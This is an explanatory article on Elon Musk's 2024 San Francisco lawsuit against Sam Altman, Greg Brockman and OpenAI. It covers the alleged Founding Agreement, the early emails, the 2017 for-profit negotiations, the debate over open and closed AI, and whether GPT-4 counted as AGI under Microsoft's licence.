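# Musk's 2024 San Francisco lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI

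## What did Musk ask the court to do, and what happened to the case?

Musk v. Altman began on 29 February 2024, when Elon Musk, who helped found ChatGPT maker OpenAI in 2015, filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court (case CGC-24-612746). He sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president; the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc.; and seven affiliated companies. Musk said Altman and Brockman had promised him a charity that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level ability, for everyone's benefit and share its technology openly. He said that by 2023 they were running a business for Microsoft's profit. OpenAI denied that anyone had made him such a promise. Musk withdrew the suit on 11 June 2024, and no judge ruled on its merits.

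### OpenAI from charity to Microsoft's partner

In his *Complaint* (2024), Musk traced OpenAI's founding to Google's 2014 purchase of the AI laboratory DeepMind. The purchase alarmed him, he said, because he thought a closed, profit-seeking company was the worst possible owner of AGI. He and PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek had tried and failed to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves. In May 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman suggested a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world, with start-up-like pay for the staff. He sent a fuller plan in June, and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

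The nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware on 8 December 2015. Its founders announced it three days later, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and Brockman as chief technology officer. Its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created it, dedicates its property "irrevocably" to charitable purposes. Under the certificate, the corporation also "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". To open source technology is to publish it for anyone to use and modify. For an AI model, this can mean publishing the program code, the trained weights (the numbers that make up a finished model), the research papers, or all of these, and the certificate does not specify which.

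Musk credited himself with the phone call that persuaded Ilya Sutskever, a research scientist at Google, to become OpenAI's chief scientist. One of Musk's companies leased OpenAI's first office and paid the rent. Musk said he gave more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020, including over $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017, about $3.5 million in 2018 and $3.48 million in 2019. Those yearly sums come to about $42 million, so he did not give a year for some $2 million of the total.

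OpenAI's March 2024 blog post gave the figure as less than $45 million, which is consistent with Musk's. Reports on the later federal trial use a smaller figure. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he invested $38 million in OpenAI in its first years. Musk's listed gifts for 2016 to 2018 add up to roughly that amount, so the smaller figure may leave out his later gifts. The money was a donation rather than an investment, and in 2019 Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in OpenAI's for-profit arm.

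Musk stepped down as co-chair of OpenAI on 21 February 2018, after talks in 2017 about turning the laboratory into a for-profit company. In *Elon Musk abruptly withdraws lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI*, Robins-Early (2024) linked his departure to a fight over control of OpenAI and its direction. Musk kept giving money for a time after he left.

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI, L.P., which could take money from investors and pay them a limited return. The nonprofit controlled this partnership through a general partner, a managing company that it wholly owned. OpenAI warned investors that the mission came before profit and that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". By 2024 the group had grown into a chain of companies with the nonprofit's board at the top. Microsoft and an OpenAI holding company were members of one of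 these companies, OpenAI Global, LLC. The board's stated duty was to humanity, not to shareholders.

On 22 September 2020, OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, its language model at the time. The licence did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. Microsoft later invested $13 billion and held a 49 percent stake, according to Engadget's *Musk withdraws his breach of contract lawsuit against OpenAI*. The stake was in the for-profit arm, since nobody can own shares in the charity.

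Musk was also a competitor of OpenAI. He founded the AI company xAI in July 2023, and in May 2024, while the state suit was pending, it raised $6 billion at a $24 billion valuation, as Scarcella reported in *Elon Musk withdraws lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI's lawyers brought up the rivalry in their first filing.

### Two promises and three breaches

The complaint centres on what Musk called the "Founding Agreement". He alleged that he, Altman and Brockman agreed in 2015 that the new laboratory would be a nonprofit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity, not for a company seeking to maximise its shareholders' profits. He alleged they also agreed that the laboratory would publish its work as open source, withholding technology only for safety reasons and not for commercial ones. Musk did not attach a signed contract titled "Founding Agreement", but alleged that the certificate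 of incorporation and a series of emails recorded these terms.

Musk said that OpenAI broke the agreement in three ways, all of them in 2023:

- It licensed GPT-4, the model that it released in March 2023, exclusively to Microsoft.
- It kept GPT-4's architecture, hardware, training method and training computation secret, and put the model behind a paywall, charging users by the token (a short fragment of text).
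- It let Microsoft occupy a seat on the nonprofit's board and exert "undue influence" there, including over what to publish and over whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

In the second allegation, Musk contrasted OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 with its handling of earlier models. He said OpenAI had released the source code and trained model of the first GPT in 2018, published the full version of GPT-2 despite its own worries about misuse, and described GPT-3 in a detailed paper in 2020. For GPT-4, it released neither the code nor a description of the internal design. Musk alleged that the reason was mainly commercial. He did so "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove from personal knowledge.

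The third allegation is weaker because the complaint is inconsistent about what Microsoft had obtained. In his account of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days, Musk wrote that Microsoft gained an "observer seat", which allows someone to attend board meetings without a vote. Later, including in the list of breaches, he wrote only of a "seat". The difference matters for a claim of control because an observer can hear what directors discuss and try to persuade them, but cannot vote on whether a model counts as AGI.

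Musk did not count the 2019 for-profit subsidiary or the 2020 GPT-3 licence as a breach. He wrote that OpenAI had set up the subsidiary, at least at first, to fund the nonprofit's mission, and he described the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence as consistent with the Founding Agreement. In the state suit, he objected to GPT-4 and what came after it. This made the alleged breach recent, but he also had to explain why OpenAI could take investors' money and sell an exclusive licence without breaking the agreement in 2020, yet break it with GPT-4.

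Musk argued that GPT-4 already amounted to AGI. He also argued on public-policy grounds that if courts allowed what OpenAI had done, founders would start companies as charities, pay for the research with tax-deductible gifts, and move the results into a business once they worked. By his estimate, a donor recovers about 50 cents of each dollar through lower state and federal taxes, so the public would pay for about half of such a company's early research. He compared himself to someone who gives money to protect the Amazon rainforest and then finds that the charity has set up a logging company.

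### The legal claims and the orders sought

Musk pleaded five causes of action, the legal grounds on which a court can grant a remedy. He brought each one against all the defendants.

| Cause of action | What it means in plain terms | What Musk alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Two sides struck a binding bargain and one broke it. | He gave money, research advice and help with recruiting in exchange for the two promises, and OpenAI broke them. |
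| Promissory estoppel | Someone reasonably relied on a promise and lost by it, so a court may enforce the promise even without a full contract. | He gave tens of millions of dollars because the defendants had repeatedly promised him an open nonprofit. |
| Breach of fiduciary duty | Someone with a legal duty to look after another's interests failed in it. | California law bound the defendants to use his gifts for the purposes for which he made them, and they used them for profit. |
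| Unfair competition | A business engaged in unlawful, unfair or deceptive practices. | The defendants raised donations from him and others under a false pretence about where the money would go. |
| Accounting | The defendant must open the books, because the plaintiff cannot otherwise work out what happened to the money. | Only OpenAI knew how it had used the donations and the technology that they paid for. |

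The second claim was a fallback for the first, because a court that found no contract might still find that a promise had been made. The third and fourth claims drew on section 17510.8 of the California Business and Professions Code, which covers charitable solicitation, so they did not depend entirely on a contract.

Musk sought court orders more than money. He asked first for specific performance, a court order to carry out a promise instead of paying damages for breaking it. This would require OpenAI to continue its "long-standing practice" of making its research and technology public. He also asked the court to forbid the defendants to use the nonprofit or its assets for the financial benefit of Altman, Brockman, Microsoft or any other particular person or entity. Taken literally, this second order would have covered most of OpenAI's commercial business.

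Musk then asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project known from press reports, or on other models still in development. Courts do not usually make rulings of this kind. Microsoft was not a defendant, though both rulings would have set the limits of its rights.

Musk's requests for money came lower on the list. He sought the return of what the defendants had received through the practices he complained of, an accounting, legal fees and interest, and compensatory and punitive damages in an amount to be proved at trial. He pledged to give any damages to a nonprofit or charity. The pledge covered only damages, not the money he wanted returned.

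### From the first filing to the change of judge

OpenAI's first move in court was to ask for the case to be classed as "complex", a California label for litigation that needs unusually close management, and given to one judge throughout. In *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation*, filed on 6 March 2024, Altman and Brockman (2024) predicted heavy argument before trial and said that the orders Musk wanted would need long supervision afterwards. Because Musk competed with OpenAI, they also expected him to use discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions, to get at the company's confidential records and technology.

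In the application, the defendants also responded to the merits of Musk's claims for the first time. "There is no Founding Agreement, or any agreement at all with Musk," their lawyers wrote. They said the evidence would show that Musk had supported a for-profit OpenAI under his own control and had left when he did not get it. They also denied in passing that OpenAI's technology was AGI.

Musk opposed labeling the case "complex". Jason Lohr, a San Francisco lawyer interviewed for Gazetteer SF's *Elon vs. OpenAI*, thought both sides were being tactical. In his view, Musk wanted to argue broad themes and "stay out of the weeds", while OpenAI wanted to discuss the details so it could show that the case was harder than Musk made it look.

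On 27 March, according to Local News Matters, OpenAI filed two further motions. One was a demurrer, a California motion arguing that a complaint states no valid legal claim even if the facts it alleges are true. The other was a motion to strike, which asked the court to remove the requests for rulings on AGI and for the most sweeping orders if any of the suit survived the demurrer. Musk responded in April that several documents read together can form a contract, and that whether one existed here was a disputed question of fact to be decided after discovery.

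The court never chose between them. On 18 April it granted the "complex" designation and assigned the case to Judge Ethan P. Schulman for all purposes. This moved the hearing on OpenAI's demurrer, its request to dismiss the case, from April to the summer. Lohr called Schulman "sharp, pragmatic, and thorough" and thought Musk would probably defeat the demurrer.

On 3 May, fifteen days after the order, Musk filed *Plaintiff Elon Musk's Motion for Peremptory Challenge to Judge Ethan P. Schulman* (2024). California law lets a party remove a judge this way once in a case, within fifteen days of notice of the assignment, on a sworn statement that the judge is prejudiced. The party does not have to prove the prejudice. One of Musk's lawyers, Iian Jablon, swore that Musk could not have a fair hearing before Schulman but gave no particulars, so the statement is not evidence that Schulman was biased.

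Schulman then took himself off the case, Local News Matters reported in *Judge assigned to handle Musk AI litigation abruptly disqualifies himself*. According to Robins-Early, Musk's challenge had forced him to step aside.

### The withdrawal in June

So Schulman was not the judge in June. It is less clear who had replaced him, because Robins-Early and Scarcella both mention a Superior Court judge but don't name one.

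According to several reports, including Bloomberg Law's *Musk Drops Suit Accusing OpenAI of Marring Founding Mission* (2024), the judge was due to hear OpenAI's argument for dismissing the case on Wednesday 12 June. But TechForge (2024), citing court filings, described the event as an informal conference about discovery, and Newsday called it a "status hearing", at which nobody appeared for Musk.

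The first description is the most likely, because it has the most reports behind it and fits the postponement of the demurrer from April to the summer. The others could also be right. A judge can hear a motion and deal with case management on the same day, and once Musk had withdrawn the suit there was no demurrer left to argue, so anything held that Wednesday was almost certainly just a status hearing.

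Musk's lawyers withdrew the case on Tuesday 11 June. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Musk could file the claims again. The lawyers gave no reason and did not say in the filing whether the two sides had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024).

Explanations for the timing are conjecture. The obvious guess is that Musk expected to lose the next day and preferred to withdraw with his claims intact. Newsday lends this some support, reporting that most legal experts thought his claims unlikely to succeed. But Lohr had expected him to survive the demurrer, and Local News Matters had thought a complete defeat at that stage unlikely, since a judge who finds a complaint inadequate may well let the plaintiff amend it. It also seems unlikely that Musk had lost interest in the quarrel, because he was attacking Apple's plans to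 use ChatGPT at the time.

Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, told Gazetteer SF that Musk might have sued to help xAI raise money and to hold back a stronger rival, but said he had no inside knowledge of Musk's strategy.

Musk filed a federal suit over the same history on 5 August 2024 and lost at trial on 18 May 2026, when the judge adopted an advisory jury's unanimous finding that he had sued too late, as WNYC reported in *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. But antitrust and other claims were still pending in July 2026 and had gone to a mediator, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

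## Did the early emails contradict Musk's account of an open nonprofit?

On 5 March 2024, five days after Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) published a blog post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, with four early emails attached. Co-founders Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba signed it. They wrote that building AGI had turned out to need far more money than a charity could raise. They also wrote that Musk had agreed a for-profit company was necessary, had wanted to control it, and had understood that OpenAI would not make AGI open source.

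The emails contradict part of Musk's account. In 2017 he negotiated for a for-profit company under his own control, and in early 2018 he wanted to attach the laboratory to Tesla, although his complaint describes him as the founder who insisted on a nonprofit. The emails weaken his account of openness less, because the secrecy he accepted was mostly for safety, and the agreement he alleged had an exception for safety. Brockman's private notes, which became public later in the federal suit, weaken OpenAI's account too.

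| Date | Sender and recipients | Content | What OpenAI offered it to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2015 | Musk to Brockman, with Altman in copy | OpenAI should announce $1 billion in funding, not $100 million | The project needed far more money than the founders first planned, and Musk promised to fill any gap |
| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever to Musk, Altman and Brockman, with a reply from Musk | OpenAI should become less open as it gets closer to building AI | Musk knew the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI |
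| 1 February 2018 | Musk to Sutskever and Brockman | OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla | Musk wanted the laboratory inside his own company |
| 26 December 2018 | Musk to Sutskever and Brockman, with Altman in copy | OpenAI needs "billions per year immediately" | Musk knew how much capital the work required |

### The three emails about money

Musk wrote the November 2015 email while commenting on a draft of OpenAI's launch announcement. He thought $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared to what Google and Facebook were spending, and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." By OpenAI's count, other donors gave the nonprofit more than $90 million, which with Musk's own gifts comes to about a seventh of the $1 billion. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early OpenAI investor, accused Musk of going back on his word, Gairola reported for Benzinga.

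The accusation is a little unfair, since OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion pledged in its first few years. A promise of large gifts to a nonprofit also fits Musk's claim that he offered money in return for a charity.

The February 2018 email is the most damaging of the four. In it, Musk forwarded a message from Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's head of AI and a former OpenAI researcher, whose name OpenAI removed from the published version. Karpathy thought OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not compete with Google. He thought turning it into a company with its own product would take a long time and distract from research, and that investors might push it in the wrong direction. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would be its "cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla build self-driving cars, and the revenue would pay for AI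 research. Musk called this "exactly right".

Tesla is a public company with a duty to its shareholders, so it is the kind of owner that Musk said the founders had ruled out. Karpathy also warned that by publishing its research OpenAI might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. This argument for secrecy was based on competition rather than safety, and Musk endorsed the message without objecting to it.

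Musk did, however, openly propose attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and his co-founders turned him down. Proposing a change to an arrangement is different from making it without the other side's consent. The word "attach" could also describe a plan in which Tesla funded OpenAI and the nonprofit survived.

In December 2018, after stepping down as co-chair, Musk wrote that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%." Hardly any charity raises billions of dollars a year, so OpenAI could fairly infer that he saw the need for investors, though he did not write that. Altman had given Musk more direct notice on 31 August, when he sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary and got no answer, as Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers recorded in the federal suit in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

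### The January 2016 thread and Musk's "Yup"

On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name OpenAI also removed, emailed Musk about interviews in which he and Altman had praised open-source AI. The correspondent thought openness would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, and linked to Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman six minutes later.

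Alexander was responding to statements like Altman's to the journalist Steven Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he skips the tests. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes along, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on the AI untested, so the least careful person sets the pace for everyone.

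The argument assumes that a very capable AI would be hard to control and that there would be a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it very quickly. Alexander thought a hard takeoff plausible because evolution took millions of years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but humans needed only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He granted that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would have the benefit of preventing anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI.

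Sutskever replied within the hour and largely accepted Alexander's reasoning. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

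In the main text of its post, OpenAI quoted Sutskever's conclusion but left out the hard-takeoff premise and the remark about recruitment. Without the premise, his argument about danger looks like general permission to keep secrets. The whole message was among the attachments, and sdan (2024), a GitHub user, posted a transcript the next day.

Musk at least raised no objection when Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told him the laboratory would one day publish less. This rules out an unconditional promise of open source, but the promise Musk alleged had an exception for safety, so he could say "Yup" to Sutskever's safety argument and still object to secrecy for profit.

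Sutskever's definition of "Open" is harder for Musk to reconcile with his account. If OpenAI owes the public the benefits of AI but not the science, it can sell access to GPT-4, publish nothing about how it works, and still call itself open. Musk may have agreed with that too, but Sutskever had made several points, and Musk's one-word reply does not show which he was endorsing or how carefully he had read them. He also sent it after the nonprofit was founded, so it is evidence of how he understood the founders' arrangement, not a record of them making it.

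The reply is more awkward for Musk because he also claimed that GPT-4 was AGI. Sutskever wanted less openness as AGI approached, so by Musk's account GPT-4 was the sort of system Sutskever had proposed to withhold. Musk answered that OpenAI kept GPT-4 secret mainly for commercial reasons. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" cites both competition and safety, so it doesn't settle which was the main motive.

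Other emails are better evidence than the "Yup". In the June 2015 plan to which Musk replied "Agree on all", Altman also proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk quoted this plan in his complaint as proof of the Founding Agreement but left that sentence out. In March 2016 Brockman showed Musk a draft answer for *Wired*, which said it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk wrote, "Sounds good." In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft charter predicting that safety and security concerns would reduce OpenAI's publishing, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine."

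Together, these replies make it hard to believe that Musk expected OpenAI to publish everything. But his complaint was about secrecy for the sake of profit, and nobody asked him to accept that in any of the three messages.

### The 2017 talks about a for-profit company

Musk covered 2017 in two short paragraphs. He said that Brockman and others suggested turning the nonprofit into a for-profit corporation, and that after several weeks he told them, "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He also told them he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and Brockman and Sutskever also said they would keep it.

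In its March 2024 post, OpenAI said instead that everyone, including Musk, had decided in late 2017 to create a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be CEO, and he withheld funding midway through the talks. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs. The others refused Musk's terms because they thought no individual should have absolute control over OpenAI. The post left out Musk's demand for a nonprofit and Altman's reassurance.

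Nine months later, OpenAI (2024) backed up its version by publishing messages from the talks in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The messages leave little doubt that Musk favoured a for-profit company that summer. In July, Brockman told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that Musk had said a nonprofit "may not be the right one now". On 11 August, after OpenAI's software beat top players at the video game Dota 2, Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's "next step". On 15 September, his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

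The evidence for Musk's three demands is uneven. On board control, Musk himself wrote to Sutskever that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but added that "this will change quickly" and described a board that might grow to sixteen seats, on which he would have about 25 percent of the influence. OpenAI nevertheless summed up his demand as "absolute control". The evidence that he wanted a majority of the shares is second-hand, from messages between Zilis and Brockman reporting that he was "fairly non-negotiable" on holding 50 to 60 percent.

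The evidence about the CEO post comes from an email that Sutskever and Brockman sent to Musk and Altman on 20 September. They reminded Musk that he had said he needed to be CEO so that everyone would know he was in charge. He had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but the talks had convinced them that control mattered a great deal to him. They feared that he could become an AGI dictator, as he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could.

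They also had doubts about Altman. They did not understand why he wanted the CEO title so much, and they asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* described the episode as a power struggle that led to Altman becoming CEO. Khosla still blamed Musk, telling Fortune (2026) that Musk had been holding the team "hostage" while Altman had to look for money elsewhere. Khosla had helped lead the first investment round in the for-profit subsidiary, so he was not a neutral source.

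Musk sent the ultimatum that he quotes in his complaint nine minutes after the email from Sutskever and Brockman. He was angrily answering two colleagues who had just refused to give him control, though the ultimatum looks like a defence of the charity when read only in the complaint. Later that afternoon he added that he was not pressing them to accept his earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

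Whatever his motives, from that day Musk was telling his co-founders that he would fund OpenAI only if it remained a nonprofit, and they told him it would. This is a clearer exchange of promises than anything he quoted from 2015.

### Brockman's private notes

In the federal suit, Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's personal files, which raised the question of whether the co-founders had meant what they told Musk. Gonzalez Rogers quoted the files in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. During the September talks, Brockman had written, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He also asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

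In November he and Sutskever met Musk and presented ways to raise more donations. After discussing OpenAI's future with Sutskever on 6 November, Brockman wrote that they really wanted a "b-corp", meaning a for-profit benefit corporation. He went on:

- "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit"
- "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie"
- "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him"
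- "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him"

Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

These notes can also be read more charitably. Brockman may have been warning himself not to make a promise he might break, and someone set on defrauding Musk would probably not have written that taking the nonprofit from him was wrong. OpenAI did not announce its for-profit subsidiary until March 2019, sixteen months after the notes, and the nonprofit kept formal control of it. But Brockman did not tell Musk about his doubts. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit", because the moral high ground was its biggest tool.

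Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". She was deciding only whether the fraud claim should go to trial. At that stage a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion, here Musk, so her remark is not a finding that Brockman lied.

She also quoted an outsider, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew, and could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no part in founding OpenAI, so he could not know what the founders had promised each other, but his impression of what the donors were paying for matched what Musk later described in court.

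### The public argument over open and closed AI

Musk's suit also started a public argument about whether companies should publish advanced AI at all. The weekend after he filed it, Khosla wrote on X that the suit "feels like a bit of sour grapes", according to Axios' *Musk vs. moguls* (2024). Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sided with Musk and accused Khosla of "lobbying to ban open source".

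Khosla asked Andreessen whether he would open-source the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to Business Insider, Khosla called AI part of a "tech economic war with China" that America had to win. Andreessen replied that if AI was like the bomb, then OpenAI was a tempting target for Chinese spies, and he called the company the "security equivalent of swiss cheese" (Hetzner, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*). This is a good reply to Khosla, since a company that withholds its work from the public may still lose it to a foreign government, but it is a poor argument for openness, because a company with bad security would usually improve it rather than publish its work.

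Both men had money at stake, as The Peak pointed out. Khosla had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, and Andreessen's firm had invested in Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models. But researchers without such investments had debated the same question for years.

The best argument for openness is about power, and Musk and Altman made it in their 2015 interview with Levy, which Slate Star Codex quoted at length. Altman reasoned that if many people have AIs of similar strength, they can stop the occasional bad actor, much as the decent majority keeps criminals in check. But if one AI is vastly stronger than the rest and goes wrong, nothing can counteract it.

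Openness also lets outsiders inspect a system instead of taking the company's word for it. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued for this in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a reply to Alexander's essay. He wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. He also expected the first human-level AI to need large computing resources, which would make it harder for a careless amateur to build one from published research.

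Hibbard's point about computing applies better to research papers than to weights. Someone who reads a paper still has to pay for the training, but someone who downloads the weights gets the finished model and needs much less hardware to run it. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user or fix a fault. This is the main argument for keeping the most capable models closed, and it covers both deliberate misuse and the possibility that people lose control of an AI system.

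The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* raises another worry, that OpenAI made it easier for others to become close rivals of DeepMind by sharing its results, including some who might care less about safety. In March 2023, Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

As Sutskever argued in 2016, the case for secrecy gets stronger as models become more capable. But secrecy also helps a company commercially, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is keeping a model closed to protect sales or because the model is dangerous. Musk's accusation about GPT-4 depended on telling these motives apart.

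### What xAI and OpenAI have released

Musk's own AI company, xAI, was also keeping its model closed when he sued. Less than three weeks later, on 17 March 2024, it published the weights of Grok-1, the 314-billion-parameter model behind its chatbot, along with code for running it. The licence lets anyone use and modify the model, including commercially. xAI did not publish the training data or the training code. Musk's complaint faulted OpenAI for keeping GPT-4's training method secret, so the Grok-1 release did not fully meet his own standard. Later that month, xAI announced an improved version, Grok-1.5, without releasing its weights.

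OpenAI and xAI both published model weights again in August 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, and xAI released Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year. Each company kept stronger models closed and sold access to them, and OpenAI's strongest models are still closed in 2026.

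## Was GPT-4 AGI, and what would that have changed for Microsoft?

GPT-4 was not AGI by OpenAI's definition, and Musk's complaint does not come close to showing that it was. He had an arguable case under the looser definition he gave in the complaint. The label mattered because Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, so Microsoft could in principle have lost the right to use GPT-4 if a court had ruled for Musk. No court did, and by April 2026 the two companies had removed that limit from the licence.

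### How the AGI carve-out worked

Microsoft's 2020 licence excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached it. To argue that Microsoft had no right to GPT-4, Musk therefore needed to show only that the model was AGI. Microsoft had already built GPT-4 into its Office software. OpenAI stated on its website that the licence and the companies' other commercial terms applied only to "pre-AGI technology".

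Fortune (2024) reported that the whole licence was supposed to expire once OpenAI achieved AGI, in which case Microsoft would have lost GPT-3 as well. But OpenAI's own wording is the better guide, and under it Microsoft would have kept everything that came before AGI.

The board's role was a problem for Musk because the directors had not declared GPT-4 to be AGI, and he was asking a judge to decide in their place. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged breach of contract* (2024) noted that a ruling could affect Microsoft's ability to put GPT-4 in its products. But a judgment normally binds only the parties to a case, and Microsoft was not one, so it could have kept arguing that its licence covered the model.

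A ruling that GPT-4 was AGI, and so outside Microsoft's licence, would not have made the model open. OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access and still kept GPT-4 secret. Musk's demand that OpenAI share AGI with the public rested on the alleged Founding Agreement, not on the licence.

### The exam scores

Musk wrote that GPT-4 was "better at reasoning than average humans". He cited three results OpenAI had published: the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE (a graduate school admissions test), and 77 percent on the Advanced Sommelier exam.

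The bar exam figure is too high. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that the figure matched a comparison with people who took the February exam in Illinois. Many February candidates failed the exam the previous July, and they score lower than other candidates. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 fell below the 69th percentile. Martínez put it at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates. Among those who passed, he put it at about the 48th percentile overall and about the 15th on the essays.

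This weakens Musk's figure more than his claim, since GPT-4 still did better than the typical first-time candidate. A bigger weakness is that he chose only good results. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" also puts the model at the 54th percentile on GRE writing and below the 5th percentile in Codeforces programming contests. The sommelier score covered only theory, while human candidates must also taste and serve wine.

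Exams are also a poor measure of whether a language model can do a job. The bar exam doesn't test whether someone can remember a client from one week to the next or notice when a plan has gone wrong, abilities that examiners can assume in a person but not in a language model.

### The "Sparks" paper

Musk's other main evidence was *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research. They had access to an early version of GPT-4 during its development. Because standard tests might have been in its training data, they made up unusual tasks. They asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams, to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They compared many of its answers with ChatGPT's.

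"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers, concluded that GPT-4's performance was "strikingly close to human-level" and that it was reasonable to call the model an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Musk quoted the second phrase in full but argued as if the words in brackets made no difference. The researchers backed up those words by reporting that GPT-4 planned badly, made things up, and could not learn from experience after its training ended. They also wrote that it did not come close to doing everything a human can do. Musk mentioned one limitation, that such models produce text piece by piece and cannot go back.

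The paper carries some weight because the researchers who wrote it worked for Microsoft, which stood to lose if GPT-4 was AGI. But Microsoft was also selling products based on the model and gained from the excitement about it. The researchers admitted that their approach was subjective and informal, and outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version. Their opinion was also not Microsoft's legal position.

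### Three definitions of AGI

| Source | What counts as AGI | Did GPT-4 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's complaint | "a machine having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human" | Arguably. It could write, translate, program and answer exam questions, though unevenly. |
| The "Sparks" paper | Broad abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at human level or above | In part. Its authors found the breadth but not the planning or the learning. |
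| OpenAI | "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" | No. It needed people to direct and check it, and it could not do most jobs. |

Musk blurred the first and last of these. He wrote that GPT-4 was superior to humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks". This sounds like OpenAI's definition, but he replaced "most" with "a wide variety" and omitted the requirement that the system be highly autonomous. Both changes make the test much easier to pass.

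OpenAI has not always used its own strict definition of AGI. In counterclaims filed in the federal suit in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) described it as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", without saying at which tasks.

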